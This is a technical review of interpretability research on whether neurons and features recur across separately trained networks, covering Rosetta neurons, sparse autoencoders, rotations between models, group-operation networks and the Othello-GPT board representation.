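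To check GPT-5.4's judgments, the researchers asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it had learned something about what the neurons respond to. But the task was fairly easy, since half of the images activated the neuron strongly and the rest came from the bottom half of the ranking. The result also doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can tell one broad feature from several narrow ones. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species.

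Kurtosis has a different weakness, because it also depends on how rare a feature is. If a neuron's single feature occurs on 0.1% of tokens instead of 1%, the kurtosis of its total rises from about 98 to about 998. Rising kurtosis could therefore mean that shared neurons in larger models detect rarer features, not that they detect features more cleanly.

The shrinking share of Rosetta neurons may also explain part of the trend. If the most selective 10% of neurons recur in a small model but only the most selective 2% do in a large one, the average Rosetta neuron would be more selective in the large model even if the selectivity of neurons as a whole had not changed. However, the remaining neurons would also become slightly more selective on average, because they would now include those between the top 2% and the top 10%. In the vision models the remaining neurons became less selective, which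 favours the capacity model. The language results fit either explanation.

Independent evidence supports the link between selectivity and recurrence. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) gave each neuron an automated interpretability score and measured its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. More interpretable neurons tended to have closer counterparts in all 12 comparisons among four vision models. The relationship was weaker among the language models GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama.

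Zhou and Klindt had predicted this relationship from a different theory. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the best solution has each neuron represent exactly one of the variables underlying the data. These conditions include having as many neurons as variables, activations that are never negative, and a pressure to keep activations small. Dravid and colleagues instead assume that there are always more features than neurons. Both theories imply that neurons which isolate a feature are more likely to recur, so the result doesn't favour either. It also doesn't test the scaling law, since Zhou and Klindt did not examine how matches change with model size.

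### A shift towards code and mathematics

If larger models isolate features further down the ranking, more of their shared neurons should respond to specialised material. To test this, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that most strongly activated each Rosetta neuron in Pythia. They sorted the passages by source and scored each category by dividing its share of the passages by its share of the whole text. Code made up about 12% of the text, so if 24% of the passages were code, its score would be 2.

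As the models grew, the scores for code and mathematics rose, while those for general prose and conversation fell. Qwen-2.5 showed the same shift towards code and mathematics, but random samples of other neurons showed no consistent change. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so seeing more code does not explain the shift in the larger ones.

The categories are broad, however. "Mathematics" is a single collection of practice problems, while scientific papers, including those on mathematics, belong to another category. The result is therefore better evidence of a shift towards specialised formats than of an increase in neurons for mathematical ideas.

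Dravid and colleagues also tested whether one Rosetta neuron was selective enough to be useful. They chose a neuron in the middle of Pythia-6.9B whose strongest activations in the Pile were on JavaScript, and used it to find JavaScript in CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, about as much JavaScript as the collection contains.

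They scored the selection with F1, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions selected. A perfect selection scores 1. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, measures how well GPT2-1.5B predicted new JavaScript after further training on each selection, and lower is better.

| Selection method | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
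| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta JavaScript neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta JavaScript neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The Rosetta neuron identified JavaScript almost perfectly. It did as well as asking Pythia-6.9B to name each function's language, and was about twice as fast because it needs only the first half of the network. It also did better than the F1 of 0.83 from a standard statistical method trained with JavaScript examples.

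The effect on training was smaller. Even random functions accounted for about 84% of the total improvement in perplexity, since GPT2-1.5B had seen little code.

The difference between the two neurons is striking, but the comparison involves only one Rosetta neuron and one non-Rosetta neuron. Both came from the same layer, and the researchers chose them by the same rule before looking at CodeSearchNet, so the results on that dataset did not influence the choice. However, the non-Rosetta neuron responded to web programming more generally, including PHP, and a model may well contain non-Rosetta neurons that are highly selective for some other subject. Repeating the test with many subjects would show how typical this difference is.

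### Do the shared neurons matter more?

The capacity model implies that shared neurons should carry the features that matter most for prediction. To test this, Dravid and colleagues set the activations of 2,672 Rosetta neurons in Pythia-160M, 7.2% of the model's neurons, to zero, and perplexity rose sharply. It rose much less when they instead zeroed the same number of other neurons from the same layers, using five random samples.

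This comparison accounts for the neurons' number and position in the network, but not for the size of their weights. Setting activations to zero also has a larger effect on neurons whose usual activation is far from zero, and replacing each activation with its average would reduce this bias. The test covers only one small model, so it is unclear whether shared neurons remain as important in larger models, where they make up a much smaller fraction of all neurons.

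## If most neurons differ, what else do separately trained networks share?

Two networks that differ only in their random seed predict text about equally well, although few of their neurons match. They may rely on different information or arrange the same information differently. To find out which, researchers look for a simple mathematical map from one network's activations to the other's.

### The same information in rotated coordinates

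In the earlier example of two networks with two neurons each, the second network's activations are the first's rotated by 45°. An input that gives (3, 1) in the first network gives about (1.41, 2.83) in the second, and rotating back recovers (3, 1). If the first network's neurons vary independently and by the same amount, each neuron in the second correlates with both of them at 0.71 or −0.71, so neither matches one particular neuron in the first.

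The more dimensions there are, the less each coordinate correlates with any single original coordinate after a random rotation. If two sets of 512 uncorrelated coordinates differ only by such a rotation, a typical coordinate's best correlation with any coordinate in the other set is only about 0.14, yet reversing the rotation recovers the original coordinates exactly.

To find the rotation, researchers run both networks on the same text and put the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per token. They then solve

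$$\min_{R}\ \lVert YR - X \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^{\top}R = I.$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its solution is $R = UV^{\top}$, where $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $Y^{\top}X$. Because $R$ is orthogonal, it can rotate or reflect the activations but can't stretch them.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that stretching a layer's coordinates would also leave a network's output unchanged if later layers compensated, so a rotation alone may not align two models. They tested this on language models from five families. For each word, they found the direction in the residual stream that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, then used it to map the directions for 300 other words from one model to the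 other. Adding a rotated direction to the second model's residual stream made that model more likely to produce the word, with 92% of the effect of the best unrestricted linear map.

This is good evidence, because the test words were not used in the fit and the transferred directions affected the second model's behavior. But some of the agreement comes from the models' final step. On a scale where 1 means two models arrange words in the same relative shape, late layers scored 0.78, while the output vectors for the words alone scored 0.64. Shuffling the words reduced the late-layer score to 0.002.

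A rotation can even align the representations of models trained on different languages. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), a rotation matched English representations to the correct French ones 98.1% of the time in a middle layer. It did not align them exactly, and more flexible maps did not improve the matching.

### Sparse autoencoders

A rotation shows that two networks hold similar information overall, but not which features they have in common. For that, researchers need a unit smaller than a layer and more dependable than a neuron, and many have turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and computes

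$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training makes $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{h}$ while keeping most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ at zero. Some SAEs do this by penalizing the size of $\mathbf{z}$, while others, called TopK SAEs, keep only the $K$ largest entries. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction.

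SAEs have two advantages over neurons for comparing networks. A dictionary can contain many more features than the layer has neurons, so each feature in superposition can have its own entry. An SAE also doesn't depend on the layer's axes. If every activation vector rotates, rotating the encoder and decoder the same way leaves $\mathbf{z}$ and the reconstruction error unchanged. Two networks that differed only by a rotation could therefore have dictionaries whose features fire on exactly the same tokens.

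### Do nine seeds of Pythia-70M differ only by a rotation?

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, used SAEs to compare nine Pythia-70M models that differ in seed. An SAE trained on one model's residual stream had negative explained variance on the others in most layers, meaning it reconstructed their activations worse than always guessing the average would. After a Procrustes rotation of the other model's activations, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect reconstruction. McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by "an essentially uniform random rotation".

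The controls support a weaker conclusion. McCann also studied a small transformer trained to track nested brackets, and fed its SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The SAE reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, almost as high as the 0.98 to 0.99 for rotated activations from another seed. Good reconstruction therefore shows mainly that the rotated activations have roughly the right mean and covariance, not that the same features fire on the same tokens.

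McCann tested that separately by correlating each feature's activations across seeds. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 across layers before the rotation, and from 0.25 to 0.44 after it. The rotation clearly captures some real similarity, but even at a correlation of 0.44, one feature's activity accounts for only about 19% of the variance in the other's. That leaves more unexplained than the "small residual" McCann describes.

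The evidence that the rotation is random also needs care. For any rotation $R$ in $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R - I \rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}(R),$$

and a random rotation has a trace close to zero. With $d = 512$, its distance from the identity should be 32.00, and McCann measured 31.99. A reordering that moved every coordinate would give 32 as well, but the fitted rotations were hardly closer to any reordering than random ones would be. The coordinates of the residual stream are therefore not just in a different order. However, fitting a rotation to two unrelated sets of activations could also produce a random-looking result, so this test can't show that the models share information. The feature correlations are better evidence for that.

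McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed and found that over 99% of the feature directions in the middle layers had a close match in another seed's dictionary, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, before any rotation was applied. This is hard to reconcile with the models' coordinates differing by a random rotation, because the feature directions should then differ by the same rotation. The best match among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.16. One possible explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same random weights and many directions moved little during training, but McCann does not say which starting seeds the SAEs used.

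The rotation also can't explain why most neurons differ. A neuron depends on the residual stream only through the product $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$, and rotating both vectors leaves this unchanged:

$$(R\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}) \cdot (R\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x}.$$

If two models differed only by a rotation of the stream and the order of their neurons, every neuron would have a perfect counterpart. The counts of universal neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M are too low for this to be true of those models. McCann's bracket models also differ by more than a rotation. McCann searched for the rotation, reordering and rescaling that best aligned two seeds' weights. The largest remaining error was at least 0.26, against a target of 0.001, and was concentrated in a feed-forward layer. A better search might reduce the error, but the result suggests that the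 models process similar information with different neurons.

### The autoencoder has a seed of its own

Two SAEs may learn different features because the models differ or because the SAEs themselves started from different random weights. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) separated these causes by training SAEs on Pythia-160M and finding each feature's highest correlation with any feature in a second set of SAEs. These correlations averaged 0.806 when only the SAE's seed changed, 0.725 when the second set came from a Pythia model with a different seed, and 0.681 when it came from Mamba, a language model without attention layers. A random baseline gave less than 0.2.

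The average match between model seeds is 0.275 below perfect, but it is 0.194 below perfect even when the model stays the same. Much of the apparent difference between models may therefore come from the SAEs.

Wang and colleagues also compared individual neurons in Pythia with units in Mamba, and the average best correlation was only 0.291. This favours comparing SAE features instead, but Mamba has no close equivalent of feed-forward neurons, so the result is weak evidence about neurons in two transformers.

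In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and varied only the random seed that set the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, had given 53% for the Pythia SAEs.

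Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. Its closest match in the other dictionary was unrelated. Even with nine SAEs to compare, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

These figures depend on the dictionary's type, size and training length. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. Agreement was higher with longer training and with the older penalty-based SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also warn that a shared seed can make dictionaries look more alike than they should. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, all started from the same seed.

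The 30% figure shows that a single SAE run does not produce a definitive list of a model's features. It does not measure how much networks differ, because it comes from only one network.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, again varying only the seed. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features fired less often, usually on surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable features, even when four times as many unstable ones were removed.

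Unstable features rarely recurred individually, but as a group they occupied a similar region of the activation space in every run. To see how this could happen, the researchers built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe points in a crowded plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set an SAE finds.

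In GPT-2, the region is much larger than a plane. The unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, and any two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked about as well on another, which is better evidence that the region is specific. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that crowding may not explain every unstable feature. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable features mostly disappeared, so stability reflects something the model learned.

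Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic that a true list of features exists. They assume that a model builds each representation from at most $K$ features out of a long fixed list, or dictionary. They prove that if the inputs cover enough combinations of features, no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer active features, and any shorter dictionary would need at least $2K$ active features for some inputs. They also predict that small SAEs recover the most common features and that larger ones keep them. In two models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,000 features.

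This is compatible with unstable features. The proof assumes that no combination of up to $2K$ features can cancel out, but any three directions in a plane can be combined to do so. A dictionary can therefore be reproducible where features point in independent directions and arbitrary where too many features share a few dimensions. The theory also fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that the features shared by all their SAEs tended to fire often.

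### Networks that learn group operations

Small networks trained on mathematical tasks avoid some of these problems, because researchers can work out in advance which features would solve the task. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine elements of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Their main example was the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two reorderings, $a$ and $b$, the network had to output the single reordering $ab$ that has the same effect as applying both.

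A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements ($\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$). Each group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, which can't be split into smaller ones. The simplest useful one for reorderings is the sign, which is 1 if a reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. It narrows the answer to half of the 120 possibilities. Another, the four-dimensional standard representation, can identify the answer completely.

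Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks convert $a$ and $b$ to matrices, multiply them, and give each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\right) = \text{tr}\left(\rho(abc^{-1})\right).$$

The score is highest when $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, which means $c = ab$. For addition on a clock face, the matrices are rotations, and this method becomes the "Clock" algorithm.

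Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, but the representations the networks learned varied by seed. Over 50 seeds on the five-object task, most networks learned two representations, typically the sign and the standard, while others learned a different set or more than two. The paper called this weak universality, meaning that networks learn solutions from a shared family, but which ones each network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

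*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) later challenged the algorithm. It repeated the setup and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign, where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, neurons responded to sets of reorderings called cosets, such as all those that put a given object in a given position. The inputs from $a$ and $b$ cancel when $ab$ belongs to the neuron's set, so a total of zero signals membership. If so, the network should still work when the ReLU is replaced by the absolute value, which also separates zero from everything else. After the replacement, the network had 100% accuracy and a lower loss.

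Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both accounts incomplete because they correctly describe individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. In their account, a representation shuffles a small set of vectors, and the network needs at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. The standard representation needs a set of five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while another four-dimensional representation needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons. Which representations a network learns depends on the seed, but those that need fewer neurons have an advantage, which helps to explain why some are more common.

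Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The program based on the coset explanation could not prove an accuracy above 0% for any of 100 networks. The one based on their own explanation proved at least 95% for 45 of them, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not be using the coset method and got results in the same direction, so those interventions only weakly support the coset explanation. Every network examined had neurons with both of the reported properties, but the claim that all the networks combine those neurons in the same way has not held up.

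### Which levels of agreement the results support

Among the four levels of universality, these studies mostly concern shared information (representational agreement) and, for group operations, shared methods (algorithmic agreement).

| Study | What differed | Agreement supported |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and Brostow | Model family | Representational, for directions that promote words |
| McCann | Model seed | Representational, but only partial |
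| Wang and colleagues | Model seed or architecture | Representational |
| Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues | SAE seed only | None between networks, since each comparison used one model |
| Chughtai and colleagues, as corrected | Model seed | Representational for a family of features; algorithmic for about half of the networks |

None of the language-model results is evidence that most individual neurons have counterparts in other networks. Two networks can share a feature direction but spread it across different sets of neurons, and a rotation or an SAE would align the networks whether or not their individual neurons matched.

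## Why look for recurring neurons in a transformer trained on Othello?

When a neuron in GPT-2 recurs across seeds, researchers still have to work out what it responds to, and nobody has a complete list of the properties of text to test. In a board game, the rules determine what is on the board after every move, so researchers can check a proposed explanation of a neuron at every position. Much of the work on games uses Othello, particularly a small transformer called Othello-GPT.

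### The rules of Othello

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. In the notation used for Othello-GPT, letters name the rows from top to bottom and numbers name the columns from left to right. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first.

In Othello, every move must capture at least one opposing disc. The player places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs in between then change colour. A player who can't capture misses the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

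Suppose Black opens with C5, one of four possible first moves. The white disc on D5 now lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White has one disc left, on E4, and can reply at C4, C6 or E6. If White plays C6, the disc on D5 lies on the diagonal between C6 and E4, so it turns white again. The disc changed colour on both moves, although neither player played on D5.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts illegal moves by the rule they break. After Black's C5, White can't play C5 because it is occupied, A1 because neither player could capture there, or F4 because only Black could.

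### A network that receives only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who compared image networks.) The model has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and about 25 million parameters. Its tokens are the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc, so the two-move game above is the tokens C5 and C6. The model starts from random weights and is never given the board, the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours.

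The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves. With random play, the next move after C5 is equally likely to be C4, C6 or E6, so the best prediction gives each a probability of one third and every other square zero. Learning to predict the next move therefore means learning which moves are legal, not learning strategy. Li and colleagues also trained a version on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games, in which players were trying to win.

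On new games, Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network and 5.17% for the version trained on championship games. To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Whole games are a harder test. When Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by drawing each move from the model's predicted probabilities, 885 were legal throughout. This implies roughly one illegal move in 500. The rate is higher than 0.01% because random draws sometimes pick low-probability moves.

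A programmer would solve this task by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do that for a whole game, because it processes up to 59 moves in parallel and has only eight layers. So it was unclear whether the model computed the board at all.

### Reading the board from the residual stream

To find out, researchers train probes. A linear probe for one square takes the stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes

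$$\text{softmax}(W\mathbf{x}),$$

where $W$ has three rows, one for each possible content of the square. The researchers adjust $W$ on positions where they know the board, then test it on new games. The weights of Othello-GPT itself stay fixed. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, $\text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2\mathbf{x}))$.

Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. Their linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, little better than the 27–29% error rate on an untrained network. Their nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time after the seventh layer.

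A nonlinear probe could compute part of the board itself from the information about moves that passes through any network. But its error on an untrained network was 26.2%, so its success on the trained one depended on something the model had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found a simpler explanation after noticing neurons that fired on every other move. The model predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so what matters is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. In the example game, the disc on E5 stays black throughout, but it is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's.

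A little algebra shows why this defeats a linear probe for black and white. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $p$ be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when $mp = 1$:

| $m$ | $p$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black |
| −1 | −1 | Black |
| 1 | −1 | White |
| −1 | 1 | White |

Plotted on a plane, these four cases form the corners of a square, with each colour at two opposite corners, so no straight line separates the colours. A nonlinear probe can separate them because $|m + p|$ is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes had learned a calculation like this.

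The error rates fit this account. Discs occupy about 47% of the squares in the data, and a linear probe can detect which squares are occupied because a square stays occupied once played. A probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time. Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong 20–23% of the time.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The table compares the probes' error rates, in per cent, with those of Li and colleagues in four of the eight layers.

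| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty (Nanda and colleagues) | 9.1 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

With the new labels, the simpler probe is more accurate than the nonlinear one in every layer, and its accuracy is at least 99% from the fifth layer on. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies within 0.1 percentage points of these. Cao and colleagues also found accuracy of about 99.4% in the later layers.

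The directions for different squares are related. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, rebuilt them from shared parts: a vector for each square, a vector for each colour and a rule for combining the two. Cao and colleagues trained a probe of this kind that was 99.2% accurate and had 58% as many parameters as a standard linear probe.

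### Evidence that the network uses the board

A probe can pick up information that has no effect on a network's predictions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also warn that probes are prone to spurious correlations. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the network's internal representation of the board and check whether the predicted moves change to match.

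In the example game after C5, suppose a researcher edits the stream so that it represents D5 as white instead of black. White's legal moves would still include C4 and E6, but B5, D3 and F5 would become legal and C6 would not be. No real game could reach this board, because Black's C5 must capture a disc. The model therefore can't have seen it in training.

Li and colleagues made such edits by gradient descent. They adjusted the stream vector in small steps until their nonlinear probe reported the new board, and repeated this in each layer from the fourth to the last. Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of a probe direction $\mathbf{d}$ to the stream:

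$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}.$$

Both groups scored the result the same way. For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, they took the model's $N$ highest-ranked moves and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out, so one wrong move counts as two errors.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
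| Gradient descent, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a direction to change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a direction to remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each average covers 1,000 cases. An average of 0.10 means about one wrong move in every 20 cases, so the model's predictions matched the edited board almost perfectly. This is good causal evidence that the model uses the board, and the fact that simple addition worked supports the linear account.

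The model may not rely only on its board representation to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a shortcut that ignores much of the board could work. Editing the board representation still worked after move 30, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so any shortcuts seem to operate alongside that representation.

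The result also depends on the training data. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and others on the model trained on championship games, which can predict a move after one sequence of moves but not after another that leads to the same board. Most of the games it produced were also invalid when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The case for using Othello to look for recurring neurons therefore applies mainly to models trained on random games.

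### From recurring neurons to explained ones

Recurrence helped Gurnee and colleagues choose which neurons to study, but it doesn't explain them. To explain a neuron, researchers need a hypothesis about what makes it fire and labels to test the hypothesis against.

A short program can replay any Othello game and label all 64 squares after every move. A researcher who suspects that a neuron fires when C4 is empty, D4 is yours and E4 is mine can use the labels to find positions where it should have fired but didn't, and positions where it fired for another reason. Nanda expected such tests to be much easier to automate than tests on language, and suggested plotting a neuron's activations separately for positions that meet the condition and positions that don't. A researcher could still miss a neuron's second function if it concerned a rare situation.

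Researchers can label a model's inputs exactly and still choose the wrong properties to label. Labeling each disc black or white was correct, but it made the simple structure in Othello-GPT hard to see. Nanda and colleagues cite this as an example of the danger of projecting human preconceptions onto a model.

Researchers can also train Othello models repeatedly, which would take far more compute with large language models. Othello-GPT has 16,384 neurons, a sixth as many as GPT2-medium, and a computer can generate as many games as the training needs. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains eight-layer models on individual rule sets and on mixtures of them, and releases the models, code and data. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares smaller, six-layer Othello models trained in two ways. Probes recovered the board much less well from a "myopic"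 model, whose computation at each position is trained only to predict the next move. That model also predicted moves less well, so the probes may have done worse simply because it had learned less.

The models need a lot of data. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello from random weights. With 2 million random games, their highest-ranked moves were illegal 8–16% of the time. With the full 20 million, every model's error was below 0.1%.

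The rules that these models have to learn are finite. A square $s$ is a legal move exactly when it is empty and, in at least one of the eight directions $d$, there is a number $k \ge 1$ for which

$$s+d,\ \ldots,\ s+kd \text{ are all yours, and } s+(k+1)d \text{ is mine.}$$

The whole board has 960 patterns, counting every possible starting square, direction and number of captured discs. A model that reliably predicts legal moves must behave as if it checks them, so researchers know in advance which conditions its neurons might detect. The network has enough neurons to give each pattern its own, but it could also combine several patterns in one neuron, spread one pattern over many neurons or use shortcuts. The networks that learned group operations also had exact rules to follow, but different seeds still led to different internal representations.

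Testing Othello models is informative even if few neurons recur. If two language models have few neurons in common, they may have learned different features. With two Othello models, researchers can first confirm that both predict legal moves and that linear probes recover the same board from both. If their neurons still don't match, the explanation can't be that one model failed to learn the board.

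In 2023, Nanda argued for studying Othello-GPT's neurons because the model might help researchers understand transformers in general. The GPT-2 study of universal neurons, which Nanda co-wrote, did not appear until January 2024. The argument that Othello-GPT can help explain recurring neurons comes from combining Nanda's earlier argument with that study.

### How well does Othello stand in for language?

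Nanda described two ways to choose a small model. Researchers can start with a specific question about language models and find a small model that suits it, or choose one that resembles language models in general and learn as much from it as possible. Nanda argued for studying Othello-GPT as a bet on the second approach. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained to predict the next token, and its task is much richer than modular addition. A single disc can change colour many times and in several directions, and the model has to compute the results for all positions at once.

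Nanda also gave reasons for caution in generalizing from Othello to language models. Othello has only 60 possible tokens, and every move is either legal or illegal, whereas language has no clear standard like this. The current board contains everything about the past that matters for the next move, which is rarely true of a text. Many tasks involved in predicting language have no equivalent in Othello, and Nanda did not expect the Othello model's specific circuits to appear in GPT-3.

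Capacity is probably the difference between Othello models and language models that matters most for recurring neurons. Nanda thought that Othello-GPT was likely larger than its task required, while language models always have more to learn than they have room for. The board takes up only about 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions if each feature has its own dimension. With less need for superposition, more neurons might respond to a single feature and have counterparts in models trained from other seeds. A high rate of recurrence in Othello models would therefore not imply a similar rate in language models.

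Another complication is that Li and colleagues trained their model with dropout. Nanda found signs of redundancy in the model, including a last feed-forward layer that compensated for changes earlier in the model. When researchers remove a neuron, redundant components can take over its function and make it look unimportant. Nanda recommended training a new model without dropout, which would also make it easier to tell whether near-duplicate neurons come from the game or from the training method.

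## What do individual neurons in Othello-GPT compute?

Some neurons in Othello-GPT detect a line of discs that makes a move legal, and others update the model's record of who owns which disc. Researchers have traced two of these neurons in detail and fitted simple rules to many more. They number layers, neurons and columns from 0, so L5N1393 is a neuron in the sixth of the eight layers, and C0 is the leftmost square of the third row. They also usually call the opponent's discs "theirs" instead of "yours".

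### A neuron that detects a legal move

Nanda found L5N1393 by comparing two 30-move games that differed only in the last move. C0 was a legal next move in the first game but not in the second. Copying this neuron's activation from the first game into the model's run on the second recovered 75% of the difference in C0's score. The reverse test, which replaced activations in the first game with those from the second, had little effect for almost any neuron. L5N1393 alone could therefore raise C0's score substantially, but the model did not depend on it. Training with dropout may have produced backups.

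To find out what the neuron responds to, Nanda examined the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, on which it fired most strongly. In these positions, D1 held an opposing disc and E2 held one of the current player's. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so if C0 is empty, the player can move there and capture the disc on D1.

The neuron's input weights suggest the same pattern. A linear probe provides a direction $\mathbf{d}$ in the residual stream for each possible content of each square, and its cosine similarity with the input weights is

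$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}, \mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}.$$

A positive value means this content makes the neuron more likely to fire, a negative value means it makes the neuron less likely to fire, and a value near zero means it makes little difference. Calculating these values for every square gives a map of the board. For L5N1393, the map mainly shows "C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine". The probe directions account for 64% of the neuron's input, so the neuron may also respond to something other than the contents of the squares.

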